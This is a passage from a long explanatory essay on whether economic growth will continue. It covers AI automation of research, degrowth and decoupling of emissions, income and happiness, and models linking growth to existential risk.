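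Neither simulation tests whether AI could make up for a shrinking population, because both assume that the population grows by 1% a year. The equations allow a rough check. Ideas start out growing by 1% a year, which makes them 3% harder to find each year, so research spending has to grow by 3% a year to keep up. Research gets a fixed share of total output, so spending on it grows as fast as output does. In the slow scenario, that is exactly 3% a year, with 2 points from output per person and 1 from population. If the population fell by 1% a year instead, research spending would at first grow by only 1%, and the growth of ideas would begin to fade. In the fast scenario, output per person starts out growing by 4.2% a year, so research spending would still grow by 3.2%, which is just enough. AI that only continued the past pace of automation would therefore not make up for a shrinking population,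 but AI that made all machines improve like computers probably would.

### The case for much faster growth

Critics of the weak-links model mostly accept its logic but dispute how long people will remain the weak links. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to outdo people at every such task that growth requires by about 2030, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. If the robots do outdo people at these tasks, a low σ would no longer tie growth to human labour, and something else, such as energy, would become the weak link.

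This forecast relies heavily on progress in robot hardware, which Bayesian Investor regards as ordinary engineering. Even so, that progress would take time, since factories would have to build hundreds of millions of robots. The economist Timothy Taylor adds on his blog, Conversable Economist, that AI cannot create land or natural resources, and that organisations and governments may be slow to adapt.

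Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, criticises the model for having a single stock of ideas that improves all tasks together, whereas companies have good reason to aim their research at whichever task is holding them back. The model also doesn't distinguish ideas that improve AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves itself. Both omissions make the model's growth too slow. Davidson and colleagues do separate AI research from other research, and they find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. Whether automation will advance that fast is an empirical question, and the first direct evidence is now coming from AI research itself.

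Research has weak links too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), surveying the debate, notes that research steps that are hard to improve could limit what AI adds to the supply of ideas. According to the *Technical primer* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, AI agents now write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

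Two tests in 2026 suggest that these remaining steps are difficult. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave AI agents thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The agents' task was to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the research questions of unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. The tests cover only three research problems, and AI companies have released stronger models since.

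Evidence from inside a leading AI company suggests the opposite. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study of Anthropic by METR, which measures what AI systems can do. METR estimates that the company's AI is improving about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It thinks AI's own contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and it found no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

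The two kinds of evidence are compatible. Researchers who no longer have to write code or run experiments can get much more done, even if they still choose the questions. But if their remaining work took up a tenth of the original time and they couldn't speed it up, automating everything else would make research at most ten times faster. For the loop to run without people, AI would have to do that tenth as well.

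AI research is also unusually easy for AI to speed up, because agents can run most experiments on a computer and check the results quickly. Drug trials and new power stations take years, however good the ideas are. A doubling in the speed of AI progress is therefore weak evidence that economic growth will double, though it is strong evidence against assuming that AI will automate research no faster than past technologies did.

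AI could prevent the Empty Planet outcome even if it develops slowly. The UN expects the world's population to keep growing until the 2080s, so AI could take over most research several decades later than optimists expect and still do so before a shortage of people began to slow it.

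## Should rich societies stop growing on purpose?

Neither physical limits nor a shortage of ideas is certain to end growth this century, so a rich society that wants to stop growing may have to do so deliberately. The case for stopping depends on two factual claims: that rising output does more environmental damage than technology can offset, and that people who are already rich gain little from the extra output.

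### From Mill to Daly

In his *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill welcomed the "stationary state", in which capital and population stop growing and which earlier economists had dreaded. He thought only poor countries still needed more production, while the richest needed fairer distribution and smaller families. Learning and morals could keep improving in the stationary state, he argued, and inventions could shorten the working day. He hoped people would choose this state long before they had to accept it.

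In Mill's Britain, output per person was roughly a tenth of today's and about 15% of babies died before their first birthday. Few of his modern admirers would want growth to have stopped then. Anyone who thinks today's output is enough needs a reason to believe they aren't making the same mistake.

John Maynard Keynes set the threshold higher. In "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren" (1930), he predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, which takes growth of 1.4–2.1% a year. People would then have met their basic needs and could work fifteen hours a week. Keynes expected growth to continue until it no longer mattered much, and he did not call for anyone to stop it.

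Keynes was about right on growth, since 2% a year from 1930 makes people nearly seven times richer by now. But full-time workers in rich countries still work more than twice the hours he predicted. They may simply want more goods, or they may be competing to meet needs whose satisfaction makes us feel superior to others, which Keynes thought might be insatiable. If everyone works longer to have a bigger house than the neighbours, a collective limit could leave everyone better off.

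The environmental argument came later. Textbooks showed goods and money circulating between households and firms, but the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen pointed out in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971) that energy and materials pass through the economy in one direction. After coal is burned, its energy still exists, but it ends up as heat too spread out to drive an engine. He concluded that even an economy of constant size would use up the Earth's deposits and eventually have to shrink. That conclusion goes too far, because the Sun delivers far more usable energy every day than people need, and with enough energy they can collect and recycle most scattered materials.

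Herman Daly, a student of Georgescu-Roegen, drew a more moderate conclusion. He described the economy as a subsystem of the Earth, which receives sunlight but hardly any new matter. The economy takes resources from the ecosystem and returns them as waste, a flow he called throughput. As throughput grows, each extra unit does less good, because people satisfy their most pressing wants first. It also does more harm, because less of the ecosystem is left. Beyond some point the harm exceeds the good, and Daly called any further growth "uneconomic". For example, another fishing boat increases the total catch when fish are plentiful, but when fish are scarce it only takes them from the other boats.

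Under Daly's rules for a steady-state economy, people should harvest forests and fish no faster than they grow back, emit waste no faster than nature absorbs it, and use up minerals and fuels no faster than they can develop renewable substitutes. Markets could then allocate resources within those limits, alongside separate limits on inequality.

It is hard to deny that an economy can be too large for its ecosystem, but whether any particular country has reached that point is a separate question. The limits apply to throughput, meaning the materials and energy an economy uses and the waste it produces, not to output measured in money.

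### The modern case

Kallis, Hickel and colleagues (2025), in *Post-growth*, review the evidence that rich countries have reached it. Giorgos Kallis and Jason Hickel are two of the best-known supporters of degrowth. "Post-growth" is an umbrella term for degrowth, steady-state economics and similar schools. These schools accept that GDP would probably fall, though they do not aim to reduce it, and ask how people could live well anyway.

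An earlier version of the argument was that resources would run out. In 1972 the report *Limits to Growth* used a computer model to project a collapse during the twenty-first century if existing trends continued. Many economists considered it refuted when commodity prices fell in the 1980s. Kallis and colleagues answer that the model's standard run showed no shortages before the 2010s. The world has more closely followed another run, in which resources are twice as large and pollution causes the collapse. Kallis and colleagues accept that matching the model for fifty years doesn't mean a collapse will follow.

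Their main concern is now damage to the climate and ecosystems. Earth scientists have proposed nine "planetary boundaries", limits within which they think humanity can operate safely. The review lists six that people have already crossed, including those for carbon emissions, biodiversity loss and fresh water. Scientists have since added a seventh, ocean acidification, to the list of those crossed.

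Economists disagree about how much climate change will cost. William Nordhaus's DICE model projected that 4.3 °C of warming by 2100 would reduce output by only 4.3%, in a world economy 7.8 times its 2015 size. The review criticises such models for leaving out abrupt climate changes, and cites newer research that puts the loss at 12% for each additional degree. Even at that rate, three more degrees would leave the economy of 2100 more than five times as large as in 2015. Lost GDP is therefore a weak reason to give up growth, and the stronger one is precaution against harms that GDP doesn't measure and the models may miss.

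### What a climate target requires

Growth is compatible with a climate target only if emissions per unit of output fall fast enough. Suppose that total output grows at a rate g and that emissions have to fall at a rate m. Emissions per unit of output then have to fall each year by

d = 1 − (1 − m) / (1 + g).

In *Is green growth happening?*, Vogel and Hickel (2023) call d the decoupling rate. For small rates, it is roughly m + g. For example, if output grows by 2% a year (g) and emissions have to fall by 5% a year (m), d is 6.9%.

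The required cut depends on the carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide (CO2) that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. If yearly emissions start at E and fall at a constant yearly rate m, they add up to E/m, so staying within a budget B requires m to be at least E/B. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) gives the remaining budgets as 150 billion tonnes for 1.5 °C, 510 billion for 1.7 °C and 1,035 billion for 2 °C.

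In a country like Britain, each person's consumption causes about 7 tonnes of CO2 a year, including emissions from making imported goods. Dividing the 2 °C budget equally among 8.3 billion people gives each person about 125 tonnes. To stay within that share, emissions have to fall by 7/125, or 5.6%, every year from now on. The table shows the decoupling rate the country would need for each target.

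| Warming limit | CO2 left per person | If output grows by 1.5% a year | If output stays flat | If output shrinks by 1.5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | 18 tonnes | 40% | 39% | 38% |
| 1.7 °C | 61 tonnes | 12.7% | 11.4% | 10.0% |
| 2 °C | 125 tonnes | 7.0% | 5.6% | 4.2% |

Britain's actual rate between 2013 and 2019 was 5.3%, according to Vogel and Hickel. At that rate, it would miss the two stricter targets by a wide margin whether or not its economy grew. It would nearly meet the 2 °C target with flat output, but would fall well short with growth of 1.5%.

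This calculation assumes that growth doesn't affect the decoupling rate, which neither side of the debate accepts. Degrowth supporters want to cut the most polluting goods first, which would make emissions fall faster than output. Green-growth supporters expect a growing economy to replace old cars and power stations sooner.

### How fast countries are decoupling

*A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use* (Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2020) is the largest review of the older evidence. It covers 835 articles, selected from more than 11,000 references up to mid-2019. Relative decoupling was common for both emissions and materials. Long-term absolute decoupling was rare, although some industrial countries had recently achieved it for CO2, less strongly when the figures included imports. The review concluded that decoupling at the observed rates could not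 deliver large, rapid cuts, and that people would also have to consume less.

Vogel and Hickel then compared individual countries' progress on emissions with what the Paris Agreement on climate change would require of them. Of 36 high-income countries, only 11 combined continuous growth with a sustained fall in consumption-based emissions between 2013 and 2019: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK. Their emissions fell by an average of 1.6% a year. At their individual rates, these countries would need 223 years on average to cut emissions by 95%.

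To stay within an equal share per person of the 1.5 °C carbon budget, these countries would have had to be cutting emissions by 30% a year by 2025, and their decoupling rates would have had to rise tenfold. Even the 1.7 °C budget required the rates to nearly quadruple. Sweden's decoupling rate, for example, was 3.4%, but the 1.5 °C path required 12.8% by 2025 and 18.6% by 2030.

Vogel and Hickel conclude that green growth is not happening. In their data, these countries were cutting emissions much too slowly to meet the targets, but growth was a small part of the problem. By 2025, Britain needed a decoupling rate of 17.4% to cut emissions by 16%, so growth added less than two percentage points to the required rate. Splitting the emissions budget equally is also an ethical choice, though a modest one, since it ignores rich countries' past emissions.

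They reply that post-growth policies would do more than stop growth. Cutting back on goods such as SUVs and flights lowers emissions per unit of output and frees workers and factories to build clean energy. They cite a scenario in which 30 European countries reduce energy demand by 55% by 2050, about half of it through lower consumption. Yet they acknowledge that similar plans for Britain, France and Germany still fall slightly short of the 1.5 °C target.

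Cutting these goods may well be wise, but a government could tax or ban them without deciding how fast the whole economy should grow. Jeroen van den Bergh, an environmental economist, calls this indifference to GDP "agrowth". Vogel and Hickel themselves reject lower GDP as a tool of climate policy. So on climate, the two camps disagree less about GDP than their names suggest, and more about how much consumption to cut.

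More countries have decoupled since Vogel and Hickel's study period. CSIRO counts 40 economies that grew while significantly reducing their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. These 40 produce 26% of the world's fossil emissions. *10 Years Post-Paris* (2025), by the British energy and climate think tank ECIU, uses consumption-based figures for 113 countries and finds absolute decoupling in 43 of them between 2015 and 2023, compared with 32 in the decade before.

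Counts of decoupled countries can make progress look faster than it is. Green's *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth*, ECIU's announcement, includes countries whose emissions rose more slowly than output. Countries with falling emissions account for 46% of world output. A country also counts as decoupled however small its emissions cut. GDP can also mislead, as in Ireland, where emissions have only stabilised while GDP boomed. The World Economic Forum's *How ‘crocodile economics’ is proving growth and climate action can thrive together* (2025) attributes much of the gap between the two to technology companies routing their profits through the country.

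Global emissions have nearly levelled off but have not begun a lasting decline. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that fossil emissions are projected to fall by 0.4% in 2026, within a range from a 1.5% fall to a 0.6% rise. Much of the fall is due to disrupted oil supplies after the Strait of Hormuz closed during the Iran conflict. Total emissions are still on course for a record 43.3 billion tonnes because fires and forest damage in south-east Asia released more CO2.

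Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, compared with 1.7% in the decade before. If world output grew by about 3% a year, emissions per unit of output fell by about 2.6% a year (the decoupling rate). Staying below 2 °C would require a decoupling rate of 7% with the same growth, or 4.2% with no growth anywhere, which is still well above the present rate.

### The green-growth reply

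Supporters of green growth answer that past rates of emissions cuts are a poor guide, because rich countries made many of their cuts when solar panels and batteries cost far more than they do now. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) reports that renewables supplied 99% of the growth in the world's electricity in 2025. It estimates that clean electrification could eliminate around 60% of global emissions at little or no extra cost. *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) finds that emissions from power stations fell 0.9% that year, although total emissions from fossil fuels and industry rose 0.7%.

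Cheap clean technology still has to spread much faster. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) concludes that clean energy is not yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline in emissions. The solar power, wind power and electric vehicles added this year will avoid about 0.5 billion tonnes of emissions, two-thirds of what rising energy demand would otherwise add. A yearly addition one and a half times as large would offset the whole increase from demand. Cutting fossil emissions by 4.2% a year would take nearly five times the current addition, or about three times if energy demand stopped rising.

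That is a substantial benefit, but rich countries could provide only part of it. The United States, the European Union and Japan produce about a fifth of the world's fossil emissions within their borders, and their emissions are falling this year. India's are rising by 4.4%, and degrowth supporters don't ask India to stop growing. Rich countries' choices about growth could have a larger effect on emissions through the goods they import and the technologies they develop.

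The degrowth case is stronger for materials. Clean energy can replace fossil fuels, but people will always need food, metal and building materials. Relative decoupling from material use is common, but Kallis and colleagues report that recent reviews find no evidence of sustained absolute decoupling once the figures include imports. One reason is the rebound effect, in which efficiency makes something cheaper and people use more of it. Studies of the United States, Britain and some other European countries find that rebounds cancel 78–101% of the expected energy savings.

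However, a total measured in tonnes is only a rough guide to environmental harm, because a tonne of gravel counts as much as a tonne of toxic metal. For materials, the sensible response is to limit the most damaging uses, as Daly's rules would. It is still an open question whether output could keep growing within such strict limits. Kallis and colleagues themselves write that green growth is possible in theory and that slow progress in the past doesn't rule it out.

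### How good is the research on degrowth?

Even if growth does too much damage, it doesn't follow that degrowth would work. In *Reviewing studies of degrowth* (2024), the economists Savin and van den Bergh examined 561 publications with "degrowth" or "post-growth" in the title. Only 17 used a formal model and 54 analysed data. They classified the other 87% as opinion.

Many of the studies with data were small or covered unusual places. One described an ecovillage in Missouri with about 30 residents. Another compared two Greek islands with populations of around 8,000 and 200. A study of why degrowth has had little influence in English-speaking countries was based on interviews with 14 Canadian activists, who all seemed to support degrowth already.

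Parrique (2024), in *A response to Savin and van den Bergh*, objects that selecting studies by title excludes much of the best work. Julia Steinberger, a co-author of the 2025 post-growth review, led a degrowth project that published 33 papers. About half of them analysed data or built models, and only two would have qualified. Haberl and colleagues' review would not have qualified either. Parrique also argues that theory is not mere opinion, since by that standard Keynes's *General Theory* would be opinion too.

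Parrique is right on both points, and "almost 90% opinion" is an unfair description of the field. But many of the omitted studies he lists measure environmental damage or the energy that a decent life requires, so they are better evidence of the problem than of degrowth as a solution. Parrique acknowledges that no country has yet tried a coordinated reduction of production and consumption, so there is little direct evidence. Savin and van den Bergh's more useful complaint is that few studies consider the effects on a whole economy, because results from a village or a cooperative cannot show how a country of 60 million people would pay its pensions.

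### Does more income still make people happier?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin described a paradox. At any given time, richer people are happier on average than poorer ones, and richer countries tend to be happier too. Yet Americans had become much richer since the Second World War without reporting more happiness. One explanation is that people get used to higher incomes. Another is that they compare themselves with others, who are also getting richer. If happiness depends only on income rank, growth cannot make everyone happier.

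Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, in rich countries as well as poor ones, and that countries tended to become more satisfied as they grew, though the United States was an exception. Easterlin replied that the link over time disappears in periods long enough to average out booms and recessions. Kallis and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the countries, the period and the measure of wellbeing.

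If satisfaction does follow the logarithm of income, an extra $1,000 does about ten times as much good for someone on $10,000 as for someone on $100,000. This is a strong argument for redistribution, but growth would still help rich countries, because each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction. If a doubling adds half a point on a ten-point scale, growth of 2% a year would add half a point every 35 years, however rich the country already was. That growth would use far more resources in a rich country than in a poor one, though, unless it were decoupled from resource use.

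Large studies of individuals support the same conclusion. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton analysed about 450,000 survey responses from Americans. Day-to-day feelings stopped improving above a household income of about $75,000, although people's overall ratings of their lives kept rising. Matthew Killingsworth, who asked people about their feelings through a smartphone app, found no such plateau. In 2023 Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalysed the data and found that happiness kept rising with income for most people and levelled off only among the unhappiest fifth, at around $100,000.

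These studies compare people at one moment, which seriously limits what they can show about growth. Someone who earns more than others has both more goods and a higher rank, and growth can give everyone more goods but cannot raise everyone's rank. Even if money makes individuals happier, general growth could raise happiness much less than these comparisons suggest.

Measures of health and basic needs give the degrowth case firmer support. According to Kallis and colleagues, countries under existing arrangements achieve the first seven of the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, including ending hunger and providing good health care and education, at a GDP of around $15,000 per person in 2011 dollars. Rich countries produce several times that. This gives modern supporters a better-founded threshold than Mill had. Public services also explain more of the improvement in social outcomes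 than income does. Still, countries at $15,000 rely on medicines and technologies that richer countries paid to develop, and by 2100 the 2015 list of basic needs may seem as inadequate as a list from 1848 does now.

The review also cites the Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI), which adds benefits such as unpaid housework to consumption and subtracts harms such as pollution and inequality. World GPI per person peaked in 1978, but world life expectancy has since risen by more than ten years, which suggests that GPI doesn't measure progress well. The timing of the peak also depends heavily on the monetary values that researchers assign to each harm.

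Shrinking an economy may affect happiness differently from merely stopping its growth. Kallis and colleagues note that some research finds happiness falls when GDP falls but doesn't rise when GDP rises. That pattern would support keeping output flat in rich countries rather than reducing it. Supporters of degrowth reply that recessions hurt mainly because people lose their jobs, and that a planned reduction would share out the remaining work. This is plausible, but no country has tested it.

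The evidence supports a limited version of the second claim. Each extra dollar of income benefits people less as they get richer, and good public services and close relationships can matter more. But the evidence doesn't show that extra income has no benefit.

### What would rich countries give up?

The largest loss could be new ideas. If rich countries hold their output flat and keep spending the same share of it on research, their research effort stays roughly constant, and in Jones's model progress slows. Poorer countries would lose too, since they use the same medicines, crops and solar panels. A society without growth could spend a larger share of its output on research, but that share cannot keep rising forever.

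Gilbert adds that a cure for cancer or a breakthrough in nuclear fusion would generate so much growth that politicians committed to degrowth would have to lower living standards on purpose. This is a good objection to a ceiling on GDP, which most degrowth supporters don't want. It is much weaker against a limit on resource use, because a cure for cancer might need very little material.

Flat output would also make it harder to care for an ageing population. Suppose a country spends 15% of its output on health and care, and the amount it needs to spend rises by 1% a year. After 30 years, health and care would take about 20% of the original output. If output stays flat, people have to cut everything else by about 6%. If output grows by 1% a year, they can spend a third more on everything else. Degrowth supporters would move workers from advertising or car making into care. This is possible,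 but people would have to accept fewer of the goods those workers used to make.

Paying for clean energy would be less of a problem. If a country has to raise its clean energy investment from 2% to 4% of output, the rest of the economy gives up about 2% for as long as the higher spending lasts. Growth of 1.5% a year would make up for that in less than a year and a half, but a country without growth could also afford the investment.

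Public support may be the hardest obstacle. Gilbert observes that voters punish governments when the economy stagnates, and that supporters of green growth doubt whether democracies would keep backing the energy transition if living standards stopped rising. Kallis and colleagues list the politics of the transition among their field's unanswered questions. Savin and van den Bergh found few studies of public support, most of which judged degrowth politically infeasible. They add that people turn to degrowth partly because voters have not supported ambitious climate policies, yet voters who reject a carbon tax seem unlikely to accept a smaller economy.

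## Would long stagnation make the future safer or more dangerous?

People already have nuclear weapons and can engineer viruses, and these dangers would remain if growth stopped. A long period without growth could therefore affect existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In this debate, "stagnation" mainly means that technology stops improving, which over long periods usually goes together with flat output per person.

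### A small risk for a long time

Suppose, purely for illustration, that existing technology carries a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe every year. If technology never changes, the chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Suppose instead that growth continues and new technology doubles the risk to 0.2% a year for one century, after which people learn to eliminate it. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%.

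After the first century, the chance that a catastrophe has happened is 10% in the stagnant world and 18% in the growing one. The two chances become equal only after 200 years, and from then on the chance is lower in the growing world.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that long stagnation could make the future more dangerous. The book defends longtermism, the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority of our time. MacAskill compares humanity to someone climbing a cliff without a rope, who will eventually tire and fall if they stay put. If there were too few people and new ideas to move past a dangerous level of technology, humanity could be stuck there for centuries without the means to protect itself.

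MacAskill doesn't expect stagnation to last forever. According to What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, some culture would eventually restart growth, though this might take many thousands of years. People would then still face all the risks of later technologies, in addition to the danger they had faced during the stagnant period. He also writes that this kind of stagnation could happen only before AI becomes as capable as people, because such AI would keep growth going.

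In a passage quoted in Bella Caledonia's *Thinking of Tomorrow from Today* (2022), he also worries about values, arguing that people in a stagnant world would have less economic reason to think critically or do science, and that hierarchy and conformity would prevail. His example is the end of the Islamic Golden Age, which, according to one hypothesis, was caused by an anti-scientific religious ideology. But in that hypothesis the ideology caused the stagnation, so the example is weak evidence that stagnation produces such ideologies.

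### Risk that rises and then falls

The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner have turned the argument into a growth model. The latest version is *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), but the details below come from the 2024 version.

They start with a world in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. The chance that humanity never suffers a man-made existential catastrophe is

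e^(−X),

where X is the sum of the risks in all future years. Humanity has a chance only if X is finite, which requires the yearly risk to fall towards zero fast enough. Faster growth reduces X because people spend fewer years at each dangerous level of technology. If technology stops improving, the same risk recurs every year, X becomes infinite and a catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Going backwards wouldn't help much either. If some disaster returned the world to the technology of 1924, the yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

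Nothing so far explains why risk should fall, so Trammell and Aschenbrenner add spending on safety. People could consume an amount A, which grows with technology, but they choose to consume only a share x of it. They give up the rest for safety, for example by banning dangerous products or paying for systems that detect pandemics. The yearly risk is

δ × A^α × x^β.

- δ sets the overall level of risk.
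- α is above zero, so better technology is more dangerous if people do nothing about it.
- β is larger than α, so people can reduce the risk if they hold their consumption constant and spend all the gains from new technology on safety.

Willingness to pay for safety depends on wealth. In a poor society, extra consumption is worth a lot, so people adopt every new technology and existential risk rises. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and staying alive matters more. At some point they start giving up consumption for safety, and the risk begins to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that some economists have proposed for pollution.

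In their simulation, technology improves by 2% a year and the risk of catastrophe today is 0.1% a year. The risk peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. They picked some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so the date of the peak is not a forecast.

The simulation suggests that changes in growth matter little unless they last a very long time. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises the 65% by 0.7 percentage points, and a ten-year halt would lower it by about as much. A 1,000-year halt at today's risk would lower it to 24%.

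With these values, people in the model living 200 years after the peak would give up more than 90% of their potential consumption for safety. They would still consume over four times as much as people did at the peak, because technology would have improved so much.

### The safest growth rate

Developing a technology can be dangerous even if the finished technology is harmless. For example, an experiment might release a virus. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this "transition risk" and call the danger from existing technologies "state risk".

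If every experiment carries a fixed risk, the total risk is the same whether people do the experiments quickly or slowly, though never doing them would avoid it. If experiments are more dangerous when many happen at once, faster growth increases the total transition risk but shortens the time that people are exposed to state risk, so the safest growth rate balances the two.

The 2025 paper concludes that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth both raises consumption and reduces risk. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), growth can be too fast for safety, but the safest rate is above zero whenever existing technology carries any risk.

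A second illustration, again with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose humanity will be safe once technology is 7.4 times as good as today's, which takes about a century at 2% growth. Until then, existing dangers carry a risk of 0.1% a year. Inventing new technology at 2% growth adds another 0.1% a year, and this added risk rises with the square of the growth rate.

| Yearly growth of technology | Years until safety | Total risk per year | Chance of catastrophe on the way |
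|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,000 | 0.101% | 64% |
| 1% | 200 | 0.125% | 22% |
| 2% | 100 | 0.2% | 18% |
| 4% | 50 | 0.5% | 22% |
| 8% | 25 | 1.7% | 35% |

The safest growth rate here is 2% a year. Some growth is always better than none, because at zero growth humanity never reaches safety. But if existing dangers were a hundredth as large, the safest rate would be just 0.2% a year, which most people would call stagnation.

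This conclusion is more cautious than Aschenbrenner's early work. His 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, also modelled risk as rising and then falling. In that model, a larger economy was more dangerous, other things being equal, and faster growth increased risk at first but improved humanity's chances in the long run. Aschenbrenner warned that even short-term stagnation "could substantially curtail the future of humanity", and later summed up the message as "it is stagnation that is risky". The newer work adds transition risk, so growth can be too fast for safety as well as too slow.

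The risk from stagnation depends on how dangerous existing technology is. The 0.1% in the simulation matches a figure that the economist Nicholas Stern assumed in his review of climate change. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, but most of that comes from future AI. He gives nuclear war and climate change about one in 1,000 each. If those were the only dangers, 1,000 years of stagnation would carry a risk of 2%. Adding his one in 30 for engineered pandemics raises this to 30%, but part of that danger comes from biotechnology that nobody has invented yet. On these estimates, stagnation looks much less dangerous than in the first illustration, where the risk was 63%.

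### If the risk never falls

The case for growth depends on the yearly risk of catastrophe eventually falling. In the first illustration, if the risk stays at 0.2% a year after the first century, the chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years is 86%, compared with 63% under stagnation. For growth to be safer over that period, the risk after the first century has to drop below about 0.09% a year.

Growth may never reach the safety at the top of MacAskill's cliff, because new technology may keep adding dangers faster than people learn to handle them. Even if growth would eventually make the world safer, the forum post *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* points out that stagnation might be better if the peak of risk is high enough. For instance, at a yearly risk of 5%, the chance of catastrophe within a century is over 99%. A stagnant world with a yearly risk of 0.1% would take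 more than 5,000 years to reach the same chance.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that if risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is eventually certain however fast the economy grows, so faster growth cannot make it more likely. That is true, but they acknowledge that growth can bring the catastrophe sooner and so shorten civilisation's life expectancy. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, humanity survives for another 1,000 years on average, and at 0.2% for 500.

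Even with ideal safety spending, survival in the model depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which the parameter γ (gamma) measures. γ is 1 if satisfaction follows the logarithm of income, as Stevenson and Wolfers's data on life satisfaction suggest. The simulation uses 1.5, a common estimate in macroeconomics. If γ is 1 or less, people never become willing to give up enough consumption for safety, and the chance of surviving for ever drops from 65% to zero.

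Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, criticises MacAskill for relying on growth models over very long periods, where small modelling mistakes have large effects. This is also a fair criticism of the risk model, which shows how growth could make humanity safer but can't be used to estimate how likely that is.

### Will richer societies pay for safety?

People seem willing to give up a lot to stay alive. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) estimates that the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or $5,000 a year for twenty years.

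Actual spending is far lower. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or little more than one cent per person. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the total effort, because it leaves out the consumption that people forgo because of regulation. Still, the gap is so large that safety spending seems unlikely to simply follow wealth. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also find current efforts on AI safety far too small. In some of their scenarios, a person who weighed the benefits against the risk of extinction would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI.

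One reason for the gap is that the model has a single planner who decides for everyone, while real countries compete. In the *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* thread on the 2019 draft, a commenter objected that fear of being conquered can drive spending on dangerous technology however rich people are. The Cold War supports this objection. The United States was one of the world's richest countries, and by 1959 it had built up an arsenal of more than 12,000 nuclear warheads.

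Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result. They argue that the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting, but rivalry between great powers has often been both.

### Could slower growth buy time?

Safety may depend on things that improve with time rather than wealth, such as treaties, trust between governments and experience with dangerous machines. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe a case where safety measures get better every year regardless of growth, while technology makes the world more dangerous. In this case, humanity has a chance of surviving for ever if technology advances slowly, but no chance if it advances fast enough to outpace the safety measures.

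The same assumption reverses the result of the first illustration. Suppose that technology stops improving and the yearly risk starts at 0.1%, but people reduce it by 1% of its level each year by dismantling weapons and improving inspections. The yearly risks then add up to about 10% over all future time, so the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is just under 10%, compared with 18% with growth. Stagnation makes an eventual catastrophe certain only if people also stop getting better at handling existing dangers.

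It is uncertain whether people would keep making progress of this kind for centuries. Knowledge of how to make existing weapons could also spread, which would increase the risk even if nobody invented anything new.

Governments can speed up some technologies and slow down others. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* suggests directing research towards goals other than faster progress, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well do more good than changing the overall speed of progress. They also stress that they are not arguing against regulation, since growth reduces risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

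Blocking a technology can have bad side effects. The forum post *safe stasis fallacy* gives the example of the campaign against nuclear power, which led to more coal burning because demand for energy kept growing. This is a good warning about blocking one technology in a growing economy, but it is weak evidence about an economy that has stopped growing.

### The degrowth critique of longtermism

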